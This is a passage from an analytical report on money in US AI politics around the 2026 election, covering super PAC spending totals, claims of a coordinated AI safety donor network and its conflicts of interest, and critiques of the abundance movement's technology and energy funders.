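| Leading the Future | Against strict or state-level rules | Andreessen, Horowitz and the Brockmans | $75.5 million raised by March 2026 |
| Think Big (Democrats) | Same | Leading the Future, $20 million; Conway, $500,000 | $21.3 million paid to Lantern by October |
| American Mission (Republicans) | Same | Leading the Future, $20 million; Lonsdale's company, $250,000 | $17.4 million paid to Summit Ridge by October |
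| Building the Future | Same | Not yet public | $2.5 million spent by 1 December |
| Public First | For regulation | AI company staff and researchers | $4.9 million raised by October |
| Jobs and Democracy (Democrats) | Same | Public First Action and Public First | $16 million spent by October |
| Defending Our Values (Republicans) | Same | Public First Action, Public First and technology workers | $7.4 million spent by October |
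| Guardrails Alliance | For regulation, against AI-industry money | AI-industry staff, teachers and professors | $1.2 million spent against Leading the Future's candidates by mid-October |
| Tomorrow Together | Same | Unclear | $4 million announced in October |

### Who compiles the figures

Most totals in circulation come from a few compilers, none of them friendly to Leading the Future. Transformer, a publication about the politics of advanced AI, runs the tracker that others use most. Its software collects FEC filings every six hours, but its staff choose which committees to include. Its editor, Shakeel Hashim, has written that Leading the Future's aim was to "throw obscene amounts of money at politicians", although the publication has also criticised Public First's secrecy. *About This Tracker* does not name Transformer's own funders.

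The Higher Ground Institute, where Gage is executive director, took its spending totals from Transformer's tracker, so its figures do not independently confirm the tracker's. White is an independent researcher who asks readers for support on her site. She is sceptical of both AI networks and openly hostile to the crypto industry's campaign spending. Campaign Legal Center wants tighter limits on all such money. The Intercept, which published Sledge's analysis, has been suing OpenAI since 2024 over the use of its articles to train ChatGPT.

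These leanings affect the choice of groups more than the sums, which anyone can check against FEC records. Tech Oversight Project's *Tracking Big Tech's AI Super PACs* (2026) listed more than $54 million in total spending by 17 committees on 12 June. Ten days later, Michigan Public reported $43.3 million, citing OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks campaign spending. Cumulative spending cannot fall, so the two totals must cover different groups or kinds of payment.

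### From $180 million given to $72.3 million spent

The same problem affects the two most quoted totals for the 2026 election. In September, Campaign Legal Center put gifts from AI companies, executives and investors at over $180 million. Gage reported that AI super PACs had spent $72.3 million by 6 November, with $27.9 million from industry-backed groups and $44.4 million from groups favouring regulation. Much of the $72.3 million came from donors not counted in the $180 million, so the $108 million difference between the totals is not the amount the industry had left.

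Campaign Legal Center's $180 million total equals the sum of two publicly available figures, the $140 million that Leading the Future's network announced and the $40 million that Anthropic gave. If Campaign Legal Center added these figures, its total can be roughly reconciled with the other total as follows.

| Step | Millions of dollars |
|---|---|
| Given by AI companies, executives and investors | 180.0 |
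| Subtract Anthropic's gifts to Public First Action | −40.0 |
| Subtract money that Leading the Future announced but its super PACs did not report receiving | −63.7 |
| Subtract money its super PACs received but did not spend on counted advertisements | −48.4 |
| Industry-backed election spending | 27.9 |
| Add election spending by groups favouring regulation | +44.4 |
| All AI super PAC spending | 72.3 |

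The first subtraction follows from Anthropic's condition. The second subtracts the $76.3 million that appears in filings from the announced $140 million. The $76.3 million consists of $75.54 million for the main committee plus the gifts from Conway and Lonsdale's company. The remaining $63.7 million may include Brockman's withdrawn $25 million and gifts to Build American AI. The third subtraction covers money still in the bank (more than $20 million after the election), consultants, other running costs and the $3 million for Florida. The $44.4 million comes mostly from other donors, such as Public First Action's anonymous backers, Larsen and the unions.

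According to Citation Needed's *Money flow*, the wider group of crypto and AI super PACs that White tracks had raised $311.9 million and spent $91.6 million directly on candidates.

The $27.9 million figure is probably too low. Hashim and Irwin had already put Leading the Future's spending at $28.4 million three weeks earlier, and Sledge's figures suggest about $35 million by late October. Subtracting Public First's roughly $23 million from the $50.7 million that the two networks spent on primaries leaves about $28 million for Leading the Future, which spent another $7.4 million on the general election. The $38.7 million that its committees paid to the Delaware companies also suggests a total above $27.9 million, though some of it bought services that do not count as independent expenditures.

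Even at $35 million, the industry's side spent less on election advertisements than groups favouring regulation, which spent $44.4 million. Which side spent more overall is unknown, because both figures exclude Build American AI's issue campaigns and anything that Public First Action bought with Anthropic's $40 million.

Gage's totals also predate the post-election reports due on 3 December. Those reports can help identify who paid for late spending by groups such as Building the Future, but they will not list the donors to Public First Action, Build American AI or Innovation Council Action.

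## Investigations alleging a coordinated AI safety network

Election filings name many of the people who pay for AI politics, but they don't show whether the groups on one side follow a common plan or who would gain from it. Since 2023, reporters, a presidential adviser, OpenAI's lawyers and conservative publications have investigated these questions about AI safety groups. Together they allege that one donor funds much of the field, that the groups it funds coordinate, and that the aim is to enrich AI companies. Any of these claims could be true without the others. The evidence is strong for a dominant donor, patchy for coordination, and weak for a plan to enrich AI companies.

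### Fellows in Congress

In October 2023, Politico reported that Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving, was paying the salaries of more than a dozen AI fellows in congressional offices, federal agencies and think tanks. The Horizon Institute for Public Service placed the fellows. According to *The truth about how the AI sausage is being made in Washington* (Lazzaro, 2023), an account of the investigation, each of the three colleagues working on AI legislation with Chuck Schumer, then Senate majority leader, had a fellow who dealt with AI or a closely related subject. Another fellow had gone directly from OpenAI to the office of Senator Richard Blumenthal, who was planning a licensing system for AI.

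Politico established who paid the fellows and where they worked. The arrangement was legal, because a 1970 law lets nonprofits pay such staff. Critics also inferred that the fellows were turning Congress's attention towards long-term dangers and away from rules that would restrict technology companies immediately. Proving this would require evidence of a bill or hearing that changed because of a fellow, and Lazzaro mentioned none.

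Tim Stretton of the Project on Government Oversight, a watchdog, called it a conflict of interest for fellows to work on policies in which their funder has an interest. Horizon replied that its programme was "not for the pursuit of particular policy goals" and that it did not screen applicants for ideology, according to the Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence*. These statements can both be true, because a fellowship founded by people who worry about advanced AI will attract applicants who share the worry, even without screening. An employee who is free to the office is also a very clear example of what Hall and Deardorff call a legislative subsidy.

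Opponents of Open Philanthropy accused it of causing too much AI regulation, two years after critics cited by Politico had feared that its money would leave AI companies with too few rules.

### The "Doomer Industrial Complex"

In October 2025 David Sacks, a venture capitalist who was then President Trump's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of pursuing regulatory capture by spreading fear. Fortune reported that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded within days and invoked Vice President JD Vance, and that the investor Reid Hoffman sided with Anthropic. Amodei also defended the company's support for SB 53, a California law that requires AI developers to publish safety plans. The law's main duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which counts against the idea that Anthropic supported it to burden start-ups. The company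 could still gain a reputation for caution.

Sacks soon repeated his complaint about the "regulatory capture playbook" of certain AI companies on a podcast, a16z's *David Sacks* (2025). The hosts included Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, two of the main donors to Leading the Future. Sacks cited no new documents and based his argument on who would benefit from regulation.

In November he extended the accusation from one company to a whole field, arguing that public distrust of AI was the product of a $1 billion campaign by a "Doomer Industrial Complex" of effective altruist billionaires. Roytburg (2025), in *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*, traced the claim to Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a researcher who has spent years mapping groups concerned with existential risk from AI. Weiss-Blatt listed hundreds of organisations and attributed more than $1 billion of their funding to a small group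 that included Dustin Moskovitz, Jaan Tallinn, Vitalik Buterin and Sam Bankman-Fried. She identified Open Philanthropy as by far the largest source.

The map is useful evidence about funding, but Sacks also used it to explain public opinion. That claim needed other evidence, and he cited a poll in which 83% of people in China but only 39% in the United States thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. A difference between two countries cannot isolate the effect of grants made in one of them, because Americans and Chinese people also differ in their experience of recent growth, their media and their trust in technology companies. A better test would compare American opinion before and after the spending, or between people who had and had not seen the groups' messages.

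Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, pointed out to Roytburg that most people worry about cheating, bias and job losses, not the dangers these donors emphasise. Open Philanthropy replied that AI had "enormous potential" to speed up science and growth but also posed unprecedented risks, and that it supported nonpartisan work to manage them. It did not dispute the size of its share.

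By August 2026, Sacks was opposing a proposal for an AI regulator modelled on FINRA, the US brokerage industry's self-regulatory body. He argued that it would in practice become a government agency that approved models before release and protected established firms, according to Shortform's *Dario Defends Himself, Datacenter Panic, AI Doomer Trap, Senate Toss-Up* (2026). This claim is easier to test than the one about public opinion. If large developers could afford approval and small ones could not, Stigler's theory would predict the outcome Sacks described. But both Amodei and OpenAI's Sam Altman supported the proposal, so it is poor evidence of a scheme particular to Anthropic and its donors.

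### OpenAI's subpoenas

Unlike the other accusers, OpenAI was able to seek private documents. In August 2025 it served subpoenas, which are legal demands for evidence, on Encode, a nonprofit that campaigns for AI safety laws, and on Encode's general counsel, Nathan Calvin, according to Krietzberg (2025), in *OpenAI's Legal Battlefield*. NBC News' *OpenAI accused of using legal tactics to silence nonprofits* (2025) reported that at least seven nonprofits that had criticised the company received subpoenas. OpenAI issued all the subpoenas as part of its court battle with Elon Musk, who had challenged its plan to restructure.

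The company asked for information about donors and for all communications that mentioned Musk, Meta or its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, according to Particle News, a news aggregator. The Midas Project, a small group that monitors AI companies, received a nearly identical demand. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, said the demand covered the group's communications with journalists.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, said the company wanted to preserve evidence and find out whether competitors had ties to its critics. He noted that Encode had sided with Musk early in the case. He also denied that OpenAI had opposed SB 53, a bill Encode was campaigning for, and said the company had only asked for the bill to match other standards, according to The Decoder.

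OpenAI had some reason to ask Encode about its contact with Musk, because Encode had filed a brief in the lawsuit. It had less reason to question the other six groups, which had no part in the suit. Encode, The Midas Project and the San Francisco Foundation, a general community foundation, all denied receiving money from Musk. Some groups reported that insurers had since refused to cover them, which harms a nonprofit whatever OpenAI intended. Several OpenAI employees publicly questioned the tactic.

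A subpoena shows only what a company suspects, and OpenAI's suspicions conflicted with Sacks's. OpenAI looked for evidence that rivals such as Musk and Meta were backing its critics, while Sacks blamed effective altruists and Anthropic. Meta was an especially unlikely backer because it was funding its own pro-industry campaigns in state politics.

### The articles of autumn 2026

The accusation became much more prominent in September 2026, when Trump administration officials attacked effective altruism by name. On 21 September, the Foundation for Freedom Online, which campaigns against what it sees as censorship, published an article about an "AI safety blob". The foundation compared AI safety experts with the researchers and officials who had worked on disinformation, relying mostly on public documents such as annual reports, biographies and essays.

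Foundation for Freedom Online's *The Emerging AI Safety Blob* (2026) used Aviv Ovadya as one of its main examples. In 2021 he suggested ways for Facebook to limit Donald Trump's account without banning it, including a seven-day delay on posts. Two years later he joined a committee that advised OpenAI on ten $100,000 grants for experiments in public participation. The report established that some people had moved from social media policy to AI policy. It inferred that they brought a programme of political control with them, but their career histories cannot prove this.

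The foundation's more serious argument was that there is a "reinforcing system" in which AI companies commission safety tests, nonprofits publicise alarming results, philanthropists pay for journalists to cover them, and the resulting fear increases demand for testing. It singled out METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced models. One of its complaints was that METR's chief executive supports open borders, which has no bearing on whether METR's tests are accurate.

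Each link in this chain exists to some extent, and people whose work depends on a problem do have a reason to stress it. But the same chain would exist if the danger were real, so someone would have to show that the tests exaggerate it, for example by repeating them. OpenAI itself disclosed the event that caused the most alarm in 2026, the break-in at Hugging Face, and it had no obvious reason to invent evidence for its critics.

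*How Effective Altruists Coordinated the AI Slowdown Narrative* (Wang, 2026) is the most detailed attempt to prove deliberate coordination. The article appeared on 29 October in the *Stanford Review*, a conservative student publication, and draws on LinkedIn profiles, election filings, accounts on an effective altruism forum and nonprofits' lists of funders.

His timeline begins on 21 July 2026 with the disclosure of the Hugging Face attack. Two days later, Representative Ted Lieu introduced the AI Kill Switch Act and Representative Jay Obernolte introduced an amended version of another AI bill. On 28 July, 1,300 employees of leading AI companies signed *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter asking the government to slow the automation of AI research. Two nonprofits, Guidelight AI Standards and Encode, gave the letter organisational support.

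Wang called this a "premeditated effort". The speed gives the claim some support, since collecting 1,300 signatures in a week takes organisation. But legislators often draft bills in advance and wait for an event that will draw attention to them, and Obernolte's bill amended an existing one. A plan written before 21 July would prove premeditation, but the documents Wang cited are biographical or financial.

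Some of the links Wang cites also do not support his claim. He presented Steven Adler, a co-founder of Guidelight, as part of the effective altruism network because Adler had worked at the Roots of Progress Institute. That institute belongs to the progress studies movement, which does not favour a slowdown. Guidelight's other leader, Page Hedley, was a director at Longview Philanthropy in 2024 and 2025. Wang noted that Longview had received $17.9 million from Bankman-Fried's fund, but the fund collapsed in 2022, before Hedley held that post. Hedley's account on the effective altruism forum, which dates from 2015, and his talk at one of the movement's conferences in 2016 are better evidence of an affiliation.

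Wang also stressed that Lieu and Obernolte had received donations from Anthropic. Companies may not give directly to federal candidates, so rankings of this kind count gifts from a company's employees and any political action committee it has. Leading the Future supported the Kill Switch Act's co-sponsor, Nathaniel Moran, so by Wang's method the bill could be linked to either side.

### A dominant donor

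The grant records support the critics' claim that one donor dominates AI safety philanthropy. Coefficient Giving doesn't deny this and has responded mainly by looking for more donors.

However, the critics tend to exaggerate the amount. In 2026 the Bull Moose Project, a conservative advocacy group, described a tight network around Coefficient Giving that had already spent $5.9 billion, with another $37.8 billion pledged. The *New York Post* reported these sums in an article about AI "doomerism" that quoted the executive director of Build American AI, Leading the Future's nonprofit. *The Proxy Battle Over A.I. Policy Is Brewing*, a commentary, called the *Post*'s account deceptive. Coefficient Giving has given roughly $7 billion to all causes, so $5.9 billion cannot be a reasonable estimate of spending on AI.

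The report also counted $611 million in gifts to candidates, dark money groups and AI safety organisations, and found that 99.8% of the candidates were Democrats. Moskovitz is one of the party's biggest donors and would probably have given much of that money even if nobody had worried about AI.

In eNCA's *Under fire over AI, effective altruism wants to tell its own story* (2026), Zachary Robinson, head of the Centre for Effective Altruism, argues that it is wrong to equate the movement with AI safety, because global health has received much more money for many years. This is a fair answer to the Bull Moose figures, but it is becoming less true of Coefficient Giving as AI's share of its grants grows.

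The Forecasting Research Institute, where Hedley is a senior adviser, gets most of its money from Coefficient Giving. An organisation that relies this heavily on one donor may avoid conflict with it, even if nobody intends that or gives an instruction.

### Coordination between grantees

AI safety groups do work together. Guidelight and Encode jointly supported *Pacing the Frontier*, as the letter's organisers said. According to TWiST Ticker's *Inside the Doomer Industrial Complex*, a *Washington Post* investigation described how ControlAI, the Future of Life Institute and the Seismic Foundation worked with influencers to spread warnings about superintelligent AI. Viewers may not realise that an influencer's video is part of an organised campaign. Build American AI has also recruited influencers, so there is reason to ask both sides for disclosure.

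Journalism grants are a more awkward case for the safety groups. The Tarbell Center pays reporters' salaries for up to two years while they cover AI at outlets that have included Bloomberg, *The Guardian* and NBC News. Dossier's *$7,600 Per Doomer Dispatch* reported that much of Tarbell's money came from Open Philanthropy, and concluded that Moskovitz was buying frightening coverage. The funding and placements show that a philanthropist with strong views on AI has increased the amount of reporting on it. They do not show that he controls what reporters write, which an investigator could check by comparing fellows' articles with those of colleagues on the same beat or with the fellows' own earlier work. Dossier's list of host newsrooms includes NBC News, which explained OpenAI's subpoenas to its readers, but Kwon himself confirmed that the subpoenas existed and what they were for.

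Jacob Coxon's resignation from Anthropic in September 2026 prompted a similar argument. Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher, left with a public warning that more than 100 million people read within a day. AI researcher Ben Goertzel (2026) argued in *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook* that Coxon had feared advanced AI long before he joined the company and had chosen his timing with help from an effective altruist network. Goertzel accepted that Coxon's fears seemed heartfelt. If he is right, the public heard a misleading story about a programmer's sudden change of heart, but help with publicity would not show that the network told Coxon to resign.

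Weiss-Blatt considers the ecosystem "top down" rather than grassroots. Roytburg reported the objection that her map lists university laboratories, nonprofits and blogs that share a vocabulary but not necessarily plans. People who read the same books and attend the same conferences often reach similar conclusions at the same time. Similarly, Sacks's work on the *Stanford Review* as a student is not evidence that he had a hand in Wang's article.

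The groups also disagree too much for a single command to be plausible, whereas Leading the Future has a far clearer chain of command. Some of the groups want published safety plans, and others want development to stop. Some people concerned about catastrophe work at Anthropic, while others protest outside its offices. *Inside Anthropic's culture clash* (Nolan, 2026) reports that more than 100 demonstrators gathered there on 19 November, the day the company's shares began trading, to demand a ban on recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build more powerful ones.

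The evidence supports the existence of a community with overlapping staff and funders, whose members cooperate openly on some campaigns and less openly on others. Internal messages could reveal closer direction, but nobody has yet published any that do.

### The claim that the aim is profit

Bass (2026), a commentator on the social network X, made the most detailed version of the allegation about profit and called for a congressional investigation. He said that Good Ventures' stake in Anthropic rose from $500 million in early 2025 to more than $7.7 billion about 16 months later and makes up most of the foundation's portfolio. Good Ventures funds the groups that warn about AI and, through other organisations, METR, which evaluates Anthropic's models. Bass argued that all of them therefore need Anthropic to succeed and cannot judge it independently.

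Kevin Bass's figures are unconfirmed, but part of his account fits what is known. Moskovitz invested early in Anthropic and served as a nonvoting observer on its board. *One of Anthropic's Biggest I.P.O. Winners Feels a Bit Uneasy* (Jacobine, 2026) quotes *New York Times* reporting that he and Cari Tuna moved their stake to a nonprofit in early 2025 so that they would not personally profit from selling it. Their spokesman declined to name the nonprofit.

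The transfer removes the simplest motive, personal gain from the shares, but the interest Bass described remains. If the nonprofit funds AI safety work, a rise in Anthropic's share price means larger grants for the field. Coefficient Giving's October 2026 rule against keeping stakes in AI companies should reduce this problem, but outsiders cannot check whether the rule covers these shares while the owner's name is secret. The couple could answer much of the criticism by disclosing the name.

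People inside the field have similar concerns. Chen (2026), in *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking*, suspected that both Moskovitz and Tallinn were heavily exposed to AI, and asked what would happen if the leading companies lost 80% of their value. On Bass's figures, such a drop would cut a $7.7 billion stake to about $1.5 billion, a loss equal to about three years of Coefficient Giving's grants to all causes at the 2026 rate. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, concluded that independent scrutiny of AI companies increasingly depends on those companies' valuations.

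Anthropic's IPO increases this dependence. Its seven co-founders have promised to give away shares that were worth $112 billion at the offering price, according to *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (Pollard, 2026). Nonprofits that hope for some of that money have a reason to stay on good terms with the company, even if it never asks them for anything.

In 2017, Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI a reported $30 million (Scribner, 2026, *This obscure philosophy has become Trump's new AI bogeyman*). Holden Karnofsky, who then led Open Philanthropy, joined OpenAI's board as part of the arrangement. Dario Amodei worked at OpenAI and advised Open Philanthropy, and he and Karnofsky shared a house. Huxiu's *了不起的盖茨比* (2026), a hostile Chinese commentary, treats that connection as part of an exclusive circle. Karnofsky later married Amodei's sister Daniela, now president of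 Anthropic, where he also works.

This was a serious conflict of interest, and Open Philanthropy disclosed the shared house and Karnofsky's engagement in its public explanation of the grant. It is weaker evidence of a profit motive, because OpenAI was a nonprofit in 2017 and the grant bought no shares. Moskovitz later fell out with OpenAI's leaders as it became more commercial, and OpenAI's president now helps fund the campaign against AI safety groups. The ties to Anthropic matter more today, because a former head of the largest safety funder draws a salary from the company and has a family interest in it. Neither Dario nor Daniela Amodei has identified as an effective altruist, though *Time* found deep ties to the movement among Anthropic's early staff and funders.

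Tallinn also has a conflict of interest. He led Anthropic's first large funding round, of $124 million, in 2021, and he is the main funder of SaferAI, which rates AI companies' safety practices. An Anthropic researcher advises SaferAI on its projects, including the ratings. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* acknowledges that three downgrades suggest the ratings "are not simply friendly", but argues that SaferAI should still publish a policy on conflicts of interest. It should, because readers need to know who paid for a rating even if it is harsh and honest.

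Several of Anthropic's investors and their grantees have called for rules or limits that would slow the company down, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that their purpose is profit for Anthropic. Encode co-sponsored SB 1047, the California bill that OpenAI opposed and that Anthropic would not support without amendments. Tallinn favours speed limits on AI development. On the day of the flotation, Moskovitz said that he and Tuna had invested "to promote safety, not racing" and that Anthropic and its rivals should slow down.

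A donor gives up little by making a statement like that, and a slowdown imposed on everyone could protect the companies already in front. Critics can reasonably make that argument about a licensing system, but it is weaker for a ban on recursive self-improvement, which would restrict Anthropic's own research at a time when investors were paying for rapid growth. Coxon's case is also hard to explain by greed, because he resigned two months before he would have received his shares.

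Anthropic denies that safety is a cover for commercial ambition. A spokesperson told Nolan that the company wanted to show "it's possible to build AI carefully and succeed commercially". The spokesperson thus conceded that Anthropic hopes to profit from a reputation for safety. That gives the company a motive but is little evidence about the nonprofits.

Some of those nonprofits no longer see Anthropic as an ally. Wang had cited Adler's donation to Jobs and Democracy, one of Public First's super PACs, as a sign that Adler shared Anthropic's politics. A month later, Adler told Nolan that Anthropic was "absolutely not the voice of the AI safety community". He added that many researchers he knew thought it was the company most likely to get everyone killed.

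## Investigations alleging that abundance serves the technology industry

Critics on the left say the abundance movement's public-spirited argument hides private interests, which is roughly what conservatives say of AI safety groups. In their view, abundance gives technology and fossil fuel donors a respectable case for deregulation. Most of the research comes from the Revolving Door Project, a watchdog that scrutinises the executive branch and corporate influence over it. The project is a partner of the left-leaning magazine *The American Prospect*, and project staff have also written for *The Nation* and *The New Republic*. Articles in several outlets can therefore look like independent confirmation when the same few people wrote them.

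### The argument about energy

The Revolving Door Project has argued since 2023 that abundance provides "useful cover for pro-corporate deregulation". Its main example is the National Environmental Policy Act, which requires federal agencies to study a project's environmental effects before approving it. Abundance writers say these reviews delay clean energy. The group responds that the vast majority of renewable projects that need a federal permit already get a shortened review or an exemption, and that the agencies are slow mainly because they are understaffed. If the group is right, weakening the reviews would help pipelines more than wind farms.

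*Why Big Oil and Big Tech Are Big Fans of Abundance* (2025), an article in The Sling by the project's Kenny Stancil, argues that AI adds a second group of beneficiaries. Data centres need a lot of electricity soon, and gas producers want to supply it. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt told a House committee that his industry needed energy "in all forms, renewable, non-renewable, whatever". The pipeline company Energy Transfer, which had given $5 million to a super PAC supporting Donald Trump, had received requests to supply gas to 70 new data centres. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, makes the same connection, calling abundance "a very convenient tool for big AI" to justify its growing energy use.

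This part of the case is plausible even if nobody planned it. A gas company with data-centre customers could be a bootlegger in Yandle's sense, gaining from faster permits even if it never gave money to the people advocating them.

A second accusation, made by The Nation (2025), is that crypto, technology and oil interests promote abundance to turn Democratic voters' anger away from billionaires and towards bureaucracy and the left. The magazine quoted Derek Thompson's view that oligarchy "does a terrible job of describing today's problems". The quotation can't show why donors gave. Thompson may simply believe what he said, although it is useful to billionaires who want Democrats to talk about something other than oligarchy.

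The Revolving Door Project and the Open Markets Institute, an anti-monopoly group, also published a critique of the abundance policies themselves. In the announcement of that report (Revolving Door Project, 2025), Stancil blamed slow progress on clean energy partly on privately owned utilities, which oppose new power lines between states because the lines threaten their profits. If he is right, the abundance movement has misdiagnosed the problem, regardless of who funds it.

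### What the researchers documented

In November 2024, The American Prospect listed four sponsors of that year's Abundance conference in Washington: Arnold Ventures, Open Philanthropy, Stand Together and Renaissance Philanthropy, which started with money from Schmidt. Schmidt sits on the boards of several AI companies, and John Arnold is on the board of Meta.

The article also traced links between the groups on stage. The Foundation for American Innovation (FAI), a conservative technology think tank, began with money from Charles Koch. FAI gave $110,000 to the Institute for Progress in 2022, and its executive director sat on the institute's board. Both of the institute's founders had worked at the Mercatus Center. The Niskanen Center had received money from Google, Arnold and Stand Together. These details show that the groups share more people and donors than a casual reader of *Abundance*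 would suspect.

The project published a longer report and an interactive diagram in September 2025, on the day the second conference opened. It has also looked at the donors behind WelcomeFest, an annual gathering of centrist Democrats at which Thompson has spoken. Common Dreams reported that the donors included Michael Bloomberg and members of the Walton family. That finding is less useful for the dispute about AI, because Bloomberg and the Waltons have many reasons to prefer centrist Democrats.

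In June 2026, The American Prospect published two leaked papers by Zack Rosen, who confirmed that both were genuine. Rosen founded the housing group California YIMBY and co-founded the Abundance Network, which organises donors and local political chapters. One paper, a pitch to wealthy donors, described an "Abundance Capital Stack" of $260 million a year, made up of $120 million from Arnold, $100 million from former Microsoft chief executive Steve Ballmer and $40 million from Dustin Moskovitz.

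Rosen told the magazine that the total was an estimate of commitments, that the figure for Arnold was wrong, and that actual grants were "probably closer to $40M", about 15% of the $260 million in the pitch. The magazine countered that two announced funds alone came to $64 million a year, citing Coefficient Giving's abundance fund, which has $120 million for three years, and the Recoding America Fund, which has $120 million for six. Those amounts work out to $60 million a year, but Rosen's figure still looks too low if both funds count. The $260 million figure is also a poor measure of actual spending, since a fundraiser has every reason to make a movement look well funded.

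Rosen's account of his own organisations deserves more weight than inferences from a diagram, because he makes the case for elite leadership in his own words. He wrote that four technology founders (Mark Zuckerberg, Moskovitz, Patrick Collison and Ken Duda) supplied more than 80% of California YIMBY's money. The Abundance Network had a budget of $8 million a year and spent another $5 million in each campaign cycle. In the pitch, he complained that small online donations make politics "dumber" and called for business leaders to take more responsibility for public institutions.

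### From shared donors to shared intent

The researchers have weaker evidence for the purpose of these ties than for the ties themselves. In Revolving Door Project's *Who is Behind the Growing Abundance Movement?* (2025), researcher Henry Burke said that most abundance supporters were "comfortable sharing a political movement and a stage" with groups that oil and technology donors fund. Attendance at a conference does show that comfort, but not that the donors decide what the other people on the stage say. The project's director, Jeff Hauser, went further and said that every wealthy person or group with an interest in deregulation had seized on abundance, but he inferred the donors' motives from what they stood to gain.

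The network's boundaries are also very wide. Revolving Door Project's *All About Abundance* (2025), a newsletter by Dylan Gyauch-Lewis, listed several members as objectionable and explained that each had either joined the 2025 conference or appeared in a "landscape" of the movement drawn up by Inclusive Abundance, its main organising group. By this rule, the movement includes Greater Greater Washington, a local group that stresses racial and environmental justice, and Americans for Prosperity, the Koch network's campaigning arm.

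It also contains the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause in AI training. The institute wants to stop AI companies from building their next models, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the network serves those companies. (The newsletter first stated that the institute had granted $100,000 to Swedish neo-Nazis. After the institute denied paying any money, the newsletter changed this to a letter of intent to a pro-Nazi publication.) Gyauch-Lewis concedes that the movement is too broad to be a coherent political faction, which makes a single hidden purpose less likely.

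Statements by abundance advocates are better evidence of intent than seating plans. Revolving Door Project's *Don't Listen to Ezra Klein* (2025) collected interviews in which Klein said that liberals had developed a "dysfunctional relationship" with technology and that *Abundance* aimed to repair it. Rosen called his network "the liberal answer to the tech elite joining the MAGA faction". Both men clearly want Democrats and technology founders to get along better. That goal could lead to softer treatment of AI companies, but it doesn't commit anyone to a position on AI rules. *Abundance* opens with an imagined future in which AI's profits are shared with everyone, which most investors would not welcome. Gyauch-Lewis reasonably asks how the authors expect to make companies share the profits.

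One grant connects abundance to AI more directly. Open Philanthropy gave Inclusive Abundance $10,000 for the Abundance Conference and filed the grant under risks from advanced AI, although it described the event as being about housing, energy and infrastructure. Staff who worked on AI evidently saw some value in the conference. The sum is too small to buy influence over an event with nine sponsors, and the grant came from a programme that mostly supports AI safety. If it had any effect, it probably helped people who want more AI regulation get a hearing.

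### The replies

Alex Trembath, who runs the Breakthrough Institute and helped organise both conferences, responded to the project from the stage in 2025, saying that the movement was "bottom-up" and that its members "found each other". Trembath (2025) pointed out that Breakthrough was almost 20 years old and that another co-host, the Federation of American Scientists, was 80, so neither could have begun as a front for a recent campaign.

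Open Philanthropy has said that it helped seed some of the most important groups in the YIMBY movement, and Rosen's pitch shows how much California YIMBY owes to a few founders. Many volunteers do attend planning meetings, but "bottom-up" describes their participation better than it describes the housing groups' funding.

Other replies defend the mixture of donors and parties. The journalist Josh Barro, like many at the conference, argued that housing reformers need votes from both parties because both include opponents of housing. In *Abundance Is a Bipartisan Project*, Barro (2025) joked that the project's file on him had missed his summer as a Koch fellow. According to Revkin, in *The Abundance Challenge*, the political scientist Roger Pielke Jr. objected to attempts to tarnish the conference through its links to billionaires. These replies answer the claim that abundance is wrong because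 of its funders, since a bad donor can fund a good argument, but they don't answer the claim that funding decides which arguments legislators hear most often.

Klein replied at more length in a *New York Times* essay, writing that "there are often different corporations on different sides of the same issue". He thinks any group can misuse power, including unions and nonprofits, so a policy that weakens corporations isn't automatically good. Luke Savage, a left-wing writer who quotes the essay in *Wonks against democracy* (2025), responded that nobody disputes this and that it misses the difference in scale. He argued that corporations have far more influence than other groups and that profit drives how they use it.

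Klein made a more concrete argument in *Abundance and the Left*, a debate with the law professor Zephyr Teachout. He said that slow, obscure procedures give special interests places to intervene, and that companies can best afford the lawyers and lobbyists to do so. His example was the Los Angeles developer Rick Caruso, who was using California's environmental law to sue over a project next to one of his malls. Teachout said that the hearing aid market was dominated by about five companies, which used the government's long comment period to delay rules that let people buy the devices without a prescription. She offered this as proof that concentrated power is the real obstacle. Her example supports Klein's argument almost as well, because the companies relied on a slow procedure to delay the rules.

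Thompson investigated the claim that monopolies among homebuilders cause high prices and concluded that the claims he checked "don't hold up". The two sides have similar views on zoning. The project also opposes restrictive zoning, and its newsletter praised the work of YIMBY groups. Housing is also the area where a technology company has the least to gain. Cheaper homes near San Francisco would help Meta recruit engineers, but they would also help every other employer and tenant in the region, and they wouldn't loosen any rules on AI.

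The movement's donors disagree about AI, which weakens the idea that they share a plan. Coefficient Giving pays for research that supports AI regulation, while Stand Together Trust is a major funder of a group that wants to override state AI laws. Open Philanthropy said in 2025 that it was becoming wrong to see the organisation as "a single unified funder making top-down decisions", since more of its money came from other donors. Those donors are mostly anonymous. Open Philanthropy was describing its growth, not responding to the Revolving Door Project.

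Some sympathetic readers distinguish between the book and the coalition. Karpf, in *What Isn't Abundance?*, agreed with Klein and Thompson that government should set priorities, pay for them and then get out of its own way, but thought the people promoting the idea were wasting their chance. The project's better criticism also concerns this difference between the book and the coalition, arguing that companies can easily take over a programme that lacks an account of corporate power. Klein has since said that the book should have discussed corporate power.

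### Six groups and their positions on AI

If abundance groups serve technology donors, their positions on AI should favour those donors even where the movement's stated aims would support a different position. The table compares six groups.

| Group | Funders with a possible interest | Positions on AI | Fit with the funders' interest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chamber of Progress | Google, Andreessen Horowitz, Waymo and others | More energy for data centres; opposed California's SB 1047 | Close |
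| Abundance Institute | Stand Together Trust | Federal preemption of state AI laws; faster energy permits | Close, though ideology explains it equally well |
| Foundation for American Innovation | Koch seed money | Faster permits for data centres and their power supply | Close on energy |
| Institute for Progress | Coefficient Giving, Collison, Schmidt Futures | Faster permits for very large data centres; against selling top Nvidia chips to China | Partial |
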